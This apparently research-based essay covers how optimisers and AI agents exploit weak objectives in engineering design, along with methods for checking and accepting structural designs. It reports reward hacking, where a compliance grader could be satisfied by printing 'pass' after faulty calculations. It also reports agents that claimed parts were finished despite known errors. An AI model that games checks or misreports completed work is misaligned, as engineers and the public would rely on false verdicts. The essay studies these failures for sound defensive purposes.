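Conventional optimisers can exploit a poor objective too. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters*, ran Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, on a stent, a small metal tube that holds a blood vessel open. Tosca reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%, but strain built up in the fixed patches beside them, which the target did not cover. The highest strain reached 2.7 times the range of the material data. Beyond that range, the material model held stress constant, so the target could not reflect the damage. Starostina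 and colleagues add that an expert might well get better results from Tosca with another set-up.

For the language model GPT-6 Astra, which redesigned the same stent, they closed four loopholes before the run:

- They fixed the objective and limits in advance.
- A design that crashed the simulation used up one of the 15 allowed runs and could never count as valid.
- Limits were absolute values, because a longer stent shortens less in percentage terms without being any better.
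- Two designs counted as different only if their scores differed by more than the noise from rebuilding and re-meshing the same design, about 2.5% of the original score.

Within those rules, GPT-6 Astra cut the strain measure by 32%. As a held-out check, the team also ran an earlier design, which had achieved about 25%, in a more detailed model that the agent had never seen. The check confirmed a real gain. The improvement was 14%, though the detailed model also used a different alloy, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. The check also revealed two drawbacks that the score had left out. Damage above the critical level spread through 8.6% of the metal instead of 7.0%, and squeezing the stent onto its balloon took about 16% more force.

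*SciDesignBench* (2026) reports no reward hacking in its training runs, in which a small model learned from simulators of molecules and drugs. But it warns that scores based on fitted data, rather than exact physics, can still be exploited.

### Physical rewards in training

The searches above apply the score while a design is being made. Developers can also build mechanics into a model beforehand, during training. A generative layout model learns from existing drawings to predict where an engineer would put walls and columns, so its basic training score measures resemblance to past designs. Wang and Liao see mismatches in data representation and design objectives as a fundamental barrier for such models. A developer can add a physical term:

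training loss = difference from the engineer's layout + w × predicted sway above the limit

Here w sets how much the sway counts in the score. Because the score is weighted, a close resemblance can outweigh a dangerous sway. If a second neural network predicts the sway to save time, the layout model may also learn to exploit that network's errors.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results its output produces rather than for how closely that output resembles training examples. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Vibe Building*, used it in *Rethinking Scientific Modeling* for automatic building modelling (AutoBM). In this task, a language model receives a description of a concrete building and writes a program that analyses its frame. The reward gives 5% of its weight to format, 25% to whether the code contains the necessary steps, and 70% to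 what happens when the code runs.

For code that runs and yields a result, the last part depends on the building's fundamental period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once. With full marks for format and steps, the total reward is:

| Error in the period | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.00 |
| 10–20% | 0.93 |
| 20–40% | 0.86 |
| Over 40% | 0.79 |

A program whose period is wrong by 50% therefore scores 79% of the maximum. The effect is milder than it looks because training compares several answers to the same problem and favours the better ones. But if the period is wrong by more than 40% in every answer, the model learns nothing from it.

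The period is also a narrow measure of a structure:

T = 2π √(m/k)

where m is the mass and k the stiffness of a simple one-storey frame. Doubling both by mistake leaves T unchanged. In an elastic model that takes its stiffness from the concrete sections, so would removing half of the reinforcing steel.

After training, Seed-Coder-8B, a small open model, passed the strictest test on 77% of 128 cases with up to five attempts each, up from 0.8%. The best untrained model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 19%. To pass, a program had to run, give a period within 30% of the reference and report that the design met the code. For a given mass, the 30% tolerance accepts a stiffness anywhere from about 0.6 to 2 times the correct value. The reference periods came from empirical formulas, not from an analysis of each frame.

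The compliance check searched the program's own output for words such as "pass" and "satisfy", with some handling of negatives, so a program could get credit for printing "pass" after a faulty calculation. Part of the improvement may come from learning to print pass or fail verdicts, because the instructions for the training programs asked for them.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues showed that training with physical feedback makes a small model much better at producing working analyses. Their test used elastic analysis of flat building frames with three to seven storeys. It did not measure twisting, joint strength or what happens after a column fails, and nobody independently checked whether the beams and columns were strong enough.

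### Failures in finished structures

All the failures in these studies happened inside a computer, and none of the studies follows a generative design through construction and years of use. They show that optimisers find loopholes, but not how often a loophole gets past engineers, officials and builders.

A confirmed collapse would prove that buildings with optimised structures can collapse, but the absence of collapses would be weak evidence of safety while the buildings are new. If 2,000 of them had each stood for five years, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 per year. That limit is more than 200 times the rate EN 1990 allows for a member in a home or office.

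Investigators may also blame a collapse on a thin slab or a missing brace without asking whether an optimiser removed the material. To find out, they would need the objective, the loads, the software version and the rejected designs, so the design firm should keep all of these for the life of the building. Records of exploits that reviewers caught before construction would be useful much sooner, because they can be collected without waiting for a collapse.

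### A procedure for finding loopholes

The following checks belong before anyone accepts an optimised design. Several of them cost little more than computer time.

1. Score some deliberately bad designs before the search starts, such as one with every member at its minimum size, one with a missing support and one with a floating part. If any of them scores well, correct the objective first.
2. Vary the loads. Tilt each one by up to 30 degrees in every direction, move it, remove it and combine it with others. Add the worst case to the design loads and search again until no allowed load makes the result much worse. Kočvara accepts a 5% increase in compliance.
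3. Inspect the best-scoring designs first, because a successful exploit tends to rise to the top. Look at the shape, the path of the forces down to the ground, and any region that the score leaves out.
4. Look for sudden jumps in the score and find the change in the design that caused each one. A jump can be genuine: GPT-6 Astra made three-quarters of its gain on the stent in the first round. A jump that nobody can explain in terms of forces and material should stop the search.
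5. Refine the mesh. Halve the cell size, keep the filter radius the same in millimetres, and compare both the score and the shape. An advantage that shrinks each time the cells do is probably numerical.
6. Change the solver. Use another type of element and, for the final candidates, a separate program, since ordinary analysis software contains errors of its own. Different settings can also lead to different designs on the same mesh, a problem that Sigmund and Petersson, in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, call local minima.
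7. Run the winner through a held-out check. If the simulation involves random numbers, use a fresh set. Ding and Do found that the best of 30 noisy results missed its own target when they ran it again, because the search had partly selected for luck.

When a check finds an exploit, the team should correct the simulator or the objective, rescore every earlier design and start the search again. It should also add the design that revealed the fault to the bad designs in step 1, so that later versions of the software have to reject it. The team needs to replace the held-out check from time to time, because each correction based on its results makes it less independent of the objective.

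## Checking the analysis behind a design

The tests for loopholes rely on calculated forces and movements, and a calculation can be wrong even when no optimiser is exploiting its errors. Engineers need to check separately whether the software solves its equations correctly (verification) and whether those equations describe the real structure (validation).

A program can solve its equations to ten decimal places even when the bridge model has a pier in the wrong place. To test the solving, engineers run problems with known exact answers, which most software vendors supply. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked study from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, recommends choosing a problem that resembles the real structure, because it also shows how small the pieces of the model's mesh need to be. Vendors cannot check in advance whether a model matches the real structure, since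 that depends on the structure's particular loads, supports and materials.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

1. Add up all the loads in the model and compare the total with a rough estimate from the drawings. A load entered in newtons instead of kilonewtons will be a thousand times too small. The engineer of the Hotel New World, who left out the building's own weight, would have found much of the expected total missing.
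2. Check equilibrium. The supports must push up as hard as the loads push down, and the turning effects of all the forces must cancel. The same is true of any single part, such as one wall, if the engineer includes the forces on its cut edges.
3. Work out the forces in a few simple members with a textbook formula.
4. Display the deflected shape with the movements magnified. A floor that rises under its load, or a joint that comes apart, usually means a mistake in the model.
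5. Refine the mesh, as in the tests for loopholes, until the forces that matter stop changing.
6. Have someone else build a second model from the drawings alone, in different software, without seeing the first model or its results.
7. Load a full-size copy of a critical part until it breaks, or load the finished structure and measure how it moves.

A program can run most of the first five on every design within minutes. None is enough alone, as the example of a simple beam shows.

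### A beam with the wrong support

Take a beam 8 m long that rests freely on a wall at each end and carries 20 kN on every metre of its length. The bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm

Now suppose that whoever builds the computer model enters one end, or both, as fixed, so that the beam cannot rotate there. The standard formulas give these results:

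| | Correct beam | One end fixed by mistake | Both ends fixed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total support force | 160 kN | 160 kN | 160 kN |
| Force at each support | 80 and 80 kN | 100 and 60 kN | 80 and 80 kN |
| Largest moment within the span | 160 kNm | 90 kNm | 53 kNm |
| Largest moment at a support | 0 | 160 kNm | 107 kNm |
| Sag, relative to the correct beam | 100% | 42% | 20% |

Both faulty models pass the check on total load. A symmetrical beam under a symmetrical load must press equally on its two walls, so checking the support forces reveals the mistake at one end, but not the one at both ends.

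The hand formula catches both mistakes only if the checker compares the right numbers. A program that looked up the largest moment anywhere in the beam would find 160 kNm in the model with one fixed end, which matches the formula. But that moment is at the fixed support and bends the beam in the opposite direction to the moment the formula gives. A concrete beam designed from this model would have plenty of steel near the top at one end, where the real beam needs almost none, and only about 56% of the steel it needs near the bottom.

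Refining the mesh would not help with either model. The results would settle more and more precisely on the wrong answer.

### Sleipner A

The Sleipner A gas platform was designed to stand in the North Sea on a hollow concrete base, 110 m high with 24 large cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down, so their walls had to resist the water's pressure.

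On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger for a test when one of these walls broke. The pumps could not keep up, and the base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*). *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, technical adviser to the owner's investigation, blamed a serious error in the finite element analysis combined with poorly anchored reinforcement. The analysis had understated the shear force at the ends of the wall, which is the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. The shortfall was about 45% according to NAFEMS and 47% according to other accounts.

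A hand check takes one line. By symmetry, each end of the wall carries half the water pressure on it. In NAFEMS's simplified geometry the wall spans 5 m, and at the depth where it failed the water pressed with about 650 kN on each square metre:

shear = 650 × 5 / 2 ≈ 1,600 kN per metre of height

An analysis that was 45% too low would have given about 900 kN.

The software had not malfunctioned, but the engineers had modelled the whole base at once, so the computers of the time could handle only a coarse mesh. They then had to calculate the shear force across the end of the wall from the stresses inside each piece of the mesh. When NAFEMS repeated this calculation with distorted pieces like those in the original mesh, the shear force was wrong by as much as 62%. The forces at the corners of the pieces gave the exact shear force on any mesh, because they always balance the applied load. Checking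 the supports of the whole model would therefore probably have missed the error, but checking the wall by itself would have exposed it.

NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been enough to design the wall, but this is less certain when the wall's strength is considered. The wall had to withstand a 70 m depth of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed at less than 105 m. It failed at about 65 m. According to Collins and colleagues, the formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at 120 m because it greatly overestimated how much the squeezing force along the wall strengthened it. An engineer who calculated the shear force correctly and trusted the code might still have approved the wall.

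The software checked several thousand places under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. Because the errors made the calculated shear too low and the calculated strength too high, it never selected the ends of the tricell walls. The project's expensive and very formal quality assurance also missed the problem. An AI reviewer that examines only the members with the highest calculated ratios of load to strength would miss such places too, so some places for manual checking should be chosen from the drawings or at random.

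After the loss, the builder tested eight sections at full scale and confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Rather than wait to find every flaw in its software, the design team designed the replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era. Most of the new base was standing before the corrected computer results arrived. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a SINTEF paper, recommends that software makers add automatic warnings for results that are likely to be wrong.

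### Modelling errors reported to CROSS

Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS) is a British scheme that lets engineers report safety problems confidentially. Because reporting is voluntary, its cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024) concerns a large house with a transfer slab, a concrete floor that carries walls with no wall directly beneath them. The designer modelled a blockwork wall on the slab as if it were concrete. Real blockwork cracks when the floor under it sags, so it adds weight but very little support. In the model, the wall acted as a beam as tall as the storey and held up the floor. Bending stiffness grows with the cube of depth, so a wall 2.4 m high is about 1,700 times as stiff as a 200 mm slab of the same width.

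According to Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, the finished slab had about half the reinforcement it needed. A crack in the wall revealed the mistake shortly before workers were due to add a 75 mm layer of screed. Engineers propped the slab and later installed a heavy steel beam underneath.

The total load in this model was correct and the forces balanced, so the model would have passed the two easiest checks. A hand calculation of the slab would have exposed the error, as would a quick look at the stresses in the wall, which the scheme's reviewers say were plainly wrong for masonry. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) reports that nobody questioned the idea behind the model, did a basic hand calculation or reviewed the model independently, and that no experienced engineer looked over the final drawings.

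The error can also be in the software's own data. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer who found a steel section with wrong figures in a program's database. The support forces and bending moments in a simply supported beam would still be right, because they don't depend on the section, but the calculated sag or strength would be wrong. A second model in the same program would repeat the error. Comparing the figures with the steelmaker's tables takes a minute, and an automated designer could do this for every section in the database and repeat it after each software update.

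ICE's *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes a building control officer who kept noticing the same calculation error, which turned out to come from the design software. None of the designers had caught it before submitting their work.

In another case, the software did not offer the type of steel tube that a staircase needed, so an inexperienced designer entered a different section. The joints could have failed under load, and the problem was found only by chance during construction, according to Building Engineer's *Critical issue with staircases in public building discovered*. An agent could make the same kind of substitution without mentioning it. If an agent substitutes a section, its answer should have the status "solved after changes", with the substituted section on the list.

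### How well people check

Human review is the usual safeguard against these mistakes, but there is little data on how well it works. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, surveyed three kinds of checking: self-checking, in which designers go over their own work; independent detailed checking, in which another engineer goes through the calculations; and overview checking, a broader look at whether the design makes sense. They proposed mathematical models of how error size, available time and the checker's experience affect each kind, but they had only limited data to compare the models with and described the results as preliminary. These results are a weak basis for assuming that a human reviewer will catch any particular share of an AI system's errors.

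The collapse of a footbridge at Florida International University shows how a review that looks independent can fail. On 15 March 2018, the bridge's 174-foot main span fell onto a Miami road during construction and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019) traced the collapse to the joint where the last diagonal and vertical members at the north end met the deck. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on this joint and overestimated its strength.

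FIGG built four models in two programs, and their results for the joints differed widely. A model of the finished bridge in one program gave the highest forces at both ends of the span, but FIGG designed every joint from the other program's results. Construction Dive reported that the true load on the failed joint was almost double FIGG's figure.

The error in strength came from a factor applied the wrong way round. The joint relied on friction, and with FIGG's assumptions the code formula was

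strength = friction factor × (clamping force from the steel + permanent compression)

Weight pressing down on the joint clamps it together and makes it stronger. Cautious designers therefore use a low estimate of that weight when calculating the joint's strength, even though they use a high one when calculating loads. FIGG multiplied the compression by 1.25, the factor meant for harmful loads, and included the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. Its estimate of the joint's strength was about 20% higher than the one federal engineers later calculated. With load and strength both wrong by these amounts, a joint that seems to be loaded to 80% of its capacity is actually loaded to about 190%.

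Florida's rules required an independent reviewer to verify the design with different programs and processes. FIGG hired the Louis Berger Group, which first quoted $110,000, then accepted $61,000 and shortened the work from ten weeks to seven. One engineer did the whole review, used a different program as required, and found a member with too much bending, which FIGG corrected.

But the review covered only the finished bridge, and the span fell during construction, before the second span and the central tower were built. OSHA's *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), from the US workplace safety agency, concludes that checking that stage could have revealed the weakness and prevented the collapse. The review did not cover the joints either. The reviewer told NTSB investigators that analysing them had been suggested early on,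 but that FIGG had not agreed to the time or money. Louis Berger certified the design although it was not qualified for complex concrete bridges. The state's website wrongly listed it as qualified.

A review can catch this kind of mistake when it covers the right stage. Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* describes a review that found the designer of a concrete building had not properly allowed for the order of construction. The brief for a review should therefore list every joint and construction stage the reviewer has to check. Someone other than the designer should set the review's scope and budget. If the reviewer is an AI agent, the design agent should not write the reviewer's instructions.

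### How reliably agents build analysis models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 measured how often systems based on language models get an analysis right. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, find the support forces in eight kinds of beam problem, a first-year engineering task. They moved the load along each beam and ran every version 500 times. When the model worked in text, it did worst on beams that extend past one support and carry loads on the overhang. It was almost always right when it wrote code for OpenSees, an established analysis program.

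The next step was to analyze whole frames. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, divided the work among several agents. Some plan the frame, others place its joints and members, and the rest assign the loads and write the code. Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, extended the approach to three-dimensional frames, including ones with setbacks, internal voids and L-shaped plans. They counted a run as correct only if every result they monitored was within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand.

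| Test | Structure | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, answers in text | Beam supported at both ends, one point load | 87% on average |
| Liu and colleagues, answers in text | Overhanging beam, combined loads | under 10% in the worst positions |
| Liu and colleagues, agent writes code | The same eight kinds of beam | over 99% |
| Geng, Liu and colleagues | 20 flat frames, up to five bays and five storeys | 99% |
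| Geng, Liu and colleagues | Three flat frames, up to ten bays and ten storeys | 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Geng, Franklin and colleagues | Ten 3D frames, up to seven storeys | 90% |

The systems in both frame studies ran on two fairly small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Llama-3.3 70B. Without the division of labour, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 37% on the 20 flat frames and GPT-4o got none right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are now well out of date, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

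The structures were simpler than most real buildings. They had vertical columns, horizontal beams, fixed bases and steady loads, and the material always sprang back when the load was removed. The flat-frame system could not model diagonal braces or cantilevers. The agents also received a complete written description, so they did not have to decide how a real support behaves or whether a wall carries load. The mistake about the blockwork wall in the CROSS case was in this kind of decision. *VFEAgent* (2026) is closer to practice because it starts from engineering drawings, as an agent would have to when building a second model for checking.

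The simplest checks would catch many of the errors in these studies. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a load stood directly over one of two supports, but Llama divided it equally between them. The forces balanced, but their turning effects did not. When Geng, Liu and colleagues ran their system on GPT-OSS alone, it left the floor load off one beam. The system's built-in checks looked for duplicated or unconnected parts and did not cover loads, but adding up the loads would have shown that 60 kN was missing. Running on Llama alone, the system put the upper floors of a frame at 13, 16 and 18 m, although the storey heights added up to 12, 14 and 15 m.

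### Why a second run is a weak check

Geng, Franklin and colleagues' system analyzed a 3D frame in less than three minutes for under $0.20, so it is easy to run the system twice and check that the answers agree before accepting a design. This catches random slips, but it is much less useful against errors that the system makes every time it analyzes a certain kind of structure.

Let q be the chance that a run gets a particular frame wrong. Two separate runs will both get that frame wrong with probability q². Averaged over many frames,

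chance that both runs are wrong = (average q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every frame is equally difficult, and the frames tested by Geng, Liu and colleagues were not. Their system averaged 79% on the 20 flat frames when it ran on Llama alone, so the average q was 21%. It failed all ten runs on at least three of those frames, which means that two runs on the same frame would both fail at least 15% of the time. If all the frames had been equally difficult, that figure would have been about 4%.

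Two wrong runs may still give different answers, which would reveal a problem. The danger is that both runs misinterpret the description in the same way and give the same answer, so comparing them would miss the error.

Repeating an analysis in a different program does not catch errors in the description of the structure that both programs use. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that turn a written problem into one common description of the frame, which the system can then convert into models for three different programs. If the common description omits a column, all three programs will analyse a frame without it, and their results will agree.

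A different language model is a better second checker. When used alone, GPT-OSS did worst on different flat frames from the ones Llama failed on. The second system should start from the drawings and the code, with no access to the first model's files or results. Before either system starts, the responsible engineer should set the largest acceptable difference between their results, perhaps 1% for the total load and 10% for the main forces, since two sound models of a real building will differ a little. A larger difference should stop the design until someone finds the cause. FIGG's models disagreed, and it went ahead with the lower forces at the ends of the span.

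Some errors would get past any number of independent models. The strength formula for the Sleipner wall and the punching formula for the deck at Champlain Towers South both came from published codes, and two separate teams would probably have used the same formulas. Errors like these show up only in physical tests. When Collins and Vecchio analysed the Sleipner wall after the accident, their first run predicted failure at a water depth of 62 m, close to the actual 65 m. They and their colleagues in Toronto had based their model of reinforced concrete on years of laboratory experiments.

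## Deciding who or what may accept a design

A good check does not help if nobody acts on the result, as happened with the Florida footbridge. Acceptance is the decision to let a design move to the next stage unchanged, and a specification has to name who or what makes that decision.

| Who or what accepts | Evidence used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The design system | Its own account of its work | Tends to repeat the mistake that produced the design |
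| A language-model judge | The brief and the design, sometimes with calculation results | Can accept a weak frame that looks plausible in writing |
| A physics engine (analysis software with code limits attached) | Calculated margins | Covers only its own model and its own list of rules |
| A licensed engineer | Drawings, calculations and experience | Has limited time and misses some errors |
| A combination | All of these | Gains little if the parts share a mistake |

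Experiments published in 2026 compare the three automated options. In most places the law still requires an engineer.

### How PE-Loop finds and accepts a design

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang and colleagues test PE-Loop (Physics-Engine-in-the-Loop), a system in which a language model proposes changes to a concrete building and a physics engine alone accepts the result. The margin formula given earlier was for upper limits. The general form is

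ρ = s × (limit − demand) / |limit|

where s is +1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one. Suppose a code requires the sideways earthquake force at the base of a building to be at least 1.6% of its weight, and the analysis gives 2.0%. The margin is −1 × (1.6 − 2.0) / 1.6 = +0.25. The worst margin must still be at least zero, so a single broken limit fails the whole design.

The search works as follows:

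1. A language model reads the brief and chooses a starting layout, including whether the building has a concrete core or shear walls (walls that resist sideways load).
2. The program analyses that layout with the largest allowed columns, 2.5 m square.
3. If the layout passes, the program looks for the smallest column that also passes. There are 45 sizes, 50 mm apart, and halving the range each time finds the answer in at most six analyses. One more analysis confirms it.
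4. If even the largest column fails, the language model sees which limits the design broke and picks one change. It can adjust the beams, concrete grade or taper, add a core or a wall, reshape the core, or change the whole system that resists sideways load. The program then returns to step 2.
5. After three such changes, or 15 analyses, the system stops and reports "escalated".

Step 3 assumes that a thicker column never reduces the worst margin. Where that is false, the system may miss a smaller column that would have passed, but the confirming analysis still stops it from accepting a failing design.

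"Escalated" means the system found no acceptable design with the changes and analyses it was allowed. That result does not prove the brief is impossible, so "escalated" belongs under "not completed" in the four-status scheme for impossible briefs.

### Results on VB-Bench

VB-Bench, the accompanying benchmark, has 3,577 buildings under six families of codes: Chinese, European, American, Indian, Japanese and New Zealand. Of these, 832 are synthetic, 2,010 are reconstructed from published descriptions, 658 are based on real buildings and 77 are towers with complex shapes. Jiang and colleagues ran their agents on 260 of the buildings. The comparison between systems depends on the 130 that need an extra core or wall, because every system did well where thicker columns were enough and none solved the 20 towers above 250 m.

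Four general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, received the same briefs, the same physics engine and the same limit of 15 analyses, but decided for themselves when to stop and what to submit. Each system ran three times per building with each of four language models. To count as fully verified, a design had to meet the code limits, survive a simulated earthquake and simulated wind that the agent had never seen, and satisfy one rule on beam proportions.

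| Language model | PE-Loop: code limits | PE-Loop: fully verified | Claude Code: code limits | Claude Code: fully verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 36% | 84% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77% | 24% | 56% | 13% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77% | 27% | 87% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 28% | 54% | 18% |

PE-Loop's results varied much less between language models than the other agents' results did, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on who or what decides whether a design is accepted than on the strength of the model. Part of the other agents' variation came from timeouts. A run that took longer than 30 minutes counted as a failure, and with Kimi K3, Claude Code exceeded that limit in 29% of its runs and another agent, Openclaw, in 93%.

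The language model did not help PE-Loop find acceptable designs more often on a separate set of 59 easier buildings, where an exhaustive search without one succeeded just as often. PE-Loop needed about half as many analyses, and 72% of its designs passed the unseen wind test, compared with 19–31% for the searches without a language model, but its designs used 5.7% more concrete than those from the exhaustive search. When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit to 25 analyses and allowed one more change of layout, the pass rate on the 130 buildings fell from 92% to 82%, because the language model sometimes altered layouts that needed no change.

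### A judge that cannot see the calculations

To isolate the effect of the verifier, Jiang and colleagues kept everything else in PE-Loop the same and let a language model decide whether each design passed. They gave the model the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no results from the analysis. They ran this version three times on each of 60 buildings.

The judge accepted 89 of the 180 designs, but 52 of those broke at least one limit, a false acceptance rate of 58.43%. A stronger language model accepted 72, of which 41 (56.94%) broke a limit. Wrong verdicts also misdirected the search, so the system delivered only 37 compliant designs with the first judge and 31 with the second, compared with 140 with the physics engine. The engine's false acceptance rate was necessarily zero, because the same engine scored the designs.

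Nobody, including a human engineer, can tell from a list of dimensions how far a 20-storey frame will lean without calculating it. The experiment therefore shows that a language model's opinion cannot replace the analysis, but not how well a model would judge a design if it were given the margins. For limits that a program can test, using such a judge would only add risk, because one line of code can check whether a margin is negative. A language model may be more useful for requirements without a number, such as the English rule that walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", where it can list reasons for doubt and leave the decision to a person.

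### One missing rule

The rule on beam proportions shows what happens when a physics engine has an incomplete list of limits. The Chinese earthquake code wants the clear span of a beam, the distance between the faces of its columns, to be at least four times its depth. Short, deep beams tend to fail suddenly in shear. In PE-Loop's standard frame the depth of a beam is 0.8 times the width of the column, b, so with columns 6 m apart the rule becomes

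(6 − b) / (0.8 × b) ≥ 4, which gives b ≤ 1.43 m

PE-Loop enlarges the columns before it considers a new layout, so it often exceeded this width. The loop's limits did not include the rule, and only about half of the designs the engine accepted satisfied it. The other agents also broke it often. On the 59 easier buildings, 43% to 51% of their otherwise acceptable designs had beams too deep for their span.

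Jiang and colleagues then put the rule into the loop and reran the 130 buildings with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the code limits in the loop | 91.28% | 61.54% |
| Fully verified | 35.64% | 45.38% |
| Average concrete | 5,610 m³ | 5,032 m³ |

The pass rate fell by a third because many designs had passed only by using columns that the rule forbids. The share of designs that met every test rose, and they used 10% less concrete. A client comparing design systems by pass rate would have chosen the worse version.

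### What the physics engine does not check

The unseen earthquake and wind tests use the same model of the building as the loop, so they cannot reveal a mistake in that model. They are also elastic, so the simulated concrete never cracks and the steel never yields. Each test shakes or pushes the building in only one direction. A real building is expected to suffer damage in a design-level earthquake, and its survival depends on how its joints behave after they crack.

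The limits in the loop mostly concern whole-building behaviour, such as how far the building leans and twists and how evenly stiffness is spread between storeys. The test software does not report the forces in individual members, so Jiang and colleagues had to leave out the Chinese limit on compression in columns. None of their limits would have caught a deck as weak in punching shear as the one at Champlain Towers South. The engine also takes the worst result from separate load cases without applying the code's load-combination factors, so passing its tests does not show that a building reaches the target reliability.

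The rate of fully verified success stayed below half even with the extra rule. Jiang and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with an independent analysis program. They state that the designs are schematic, that no licensed engineer has reviewed them, and that a pass means a design complies with the listed clauses, not that a building would be safe.

### Repair loops, evidence chains and measured claims

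Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a repair loop that uses finite element analysis and a code checker to correct designs for beams, trusses and small frames. When a design fails, the system sends the language model how far the design missed the limit and which way to change it, for example that the sag is 21% over the limit and the beam must not become shallower. It repeats this up to ten times, then tries to improve the score of designs that already comply.

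Compliance over 44 cases rose from 56.8% without the loop to 98.6% with it. Adding tools or more agents without the loop made no difference, and all three such versions scored exactly 56.8%. Each of the two main figures comes from 440 runs, ten per case, but the language model gave nearly the same answer every time, so the runs provide little more evidence than one run per case would. The loop also used 5.8% less material, and the average of the lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. These simple structures still have ample strength, but if the specification does not set a minimum safety margin, the system could keep removing material.

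About six closed-loop runs ended without a compliant design, all of them on frames whose layout was wrong from the start. The system can change the size of members but not their arrangement. It marked these designs as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to an engineer.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the structural model, the validation results and the output of each calculation. Every later step must use those records instead of the conversation text, so the final report can cite only calculations that took place. On 50 standard analysis tasks, the full system completed 82.9% of attempts correctly across nine language models, compared with 22.0% when the agents had only general instructions.

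The general agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but the model matched the reference in only 25.0%, so the fact that a file opens and runs is weak evidence that it describes the right building. The two versions differ in their instructions, expected records and validation guidance, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. The full system succeeded in 53.2% of attempts when it started from images or CAD drawings, as a real second checker would.

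*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), the study closest to the question of acceptance, asked four language models to write programs that build 13 machine parts, such as flanges and stepped shafts. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent reported that it was finished and the part was a valid solid, but at least one measured property was wrong. Agents that answered in one go failed silently in 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%), compared with 5 of 156 (3.2%) for agents that had to see measurements of their final part before they could report completion.

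The drop also depended on requiring agents to measure a version before reporting it complete. When agents received the same measurements but could report completion on a version they had not measured, silent failures rose to 14 of 156. This difference is not quite statistically significant because there were so few failures, and Rodrigues and colleagues ran part of the comparison three months later. The difference in the accuracy of completion reports was clearer, with only 68% correct under the looser rule compared with 96% under the stricter one.

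Some agents reported success despite having evidence to the contrary. One made a bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm, noted the shortfall in its reply, and still reported the part as done with a confidence of 0.60.

The grading program also missed some failures. After Rodrigues and colleagues added checks such as the depth of each hole, 18 of 519 earlier verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The old checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. A mechanical engineer on the team then graded 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts and disagreed with it on 14. Ten of those disagreements came from one bracket whose description could be read two ways.

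| Study | What accepts the design | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Physics engine | 58.43% of designs accepted by a language-model judge broke a limit | Member and joint strength, damage after cracking |
| Luo and colleagues | Finite element analysis and code checker | Compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6% | Changes of layout, 3D structures, a separate final check |
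| Qin and colleagues | Comparison with a reference model and results | 82.9% success against 22.0% | Whether the structure in the task was a good design |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | The agent, after measurement | Silent failures fell from 14.1% to 3.2% | Buildings, loads and strength |

All four studies found that a fluent answer is weak evidence and that calculations or measurements from outside the language model help a great deal. They differ on whether the model may give the verdict. Rodrigues and colleagues let the model give it, and about 4% of its completion reports were still wrong. That rate may be tolerable for a bushing that someone will inspect before use, but it is far too high for a building. No licensed engineer took responsibility for a design in any of the studies, and none of the designs were built.

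### What an engineer's seal requires

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing certifies having had "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the model law for American licensing boards, which defines the term as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer has to take part from conception to completion, and reviewing only the finished drawings does not count.

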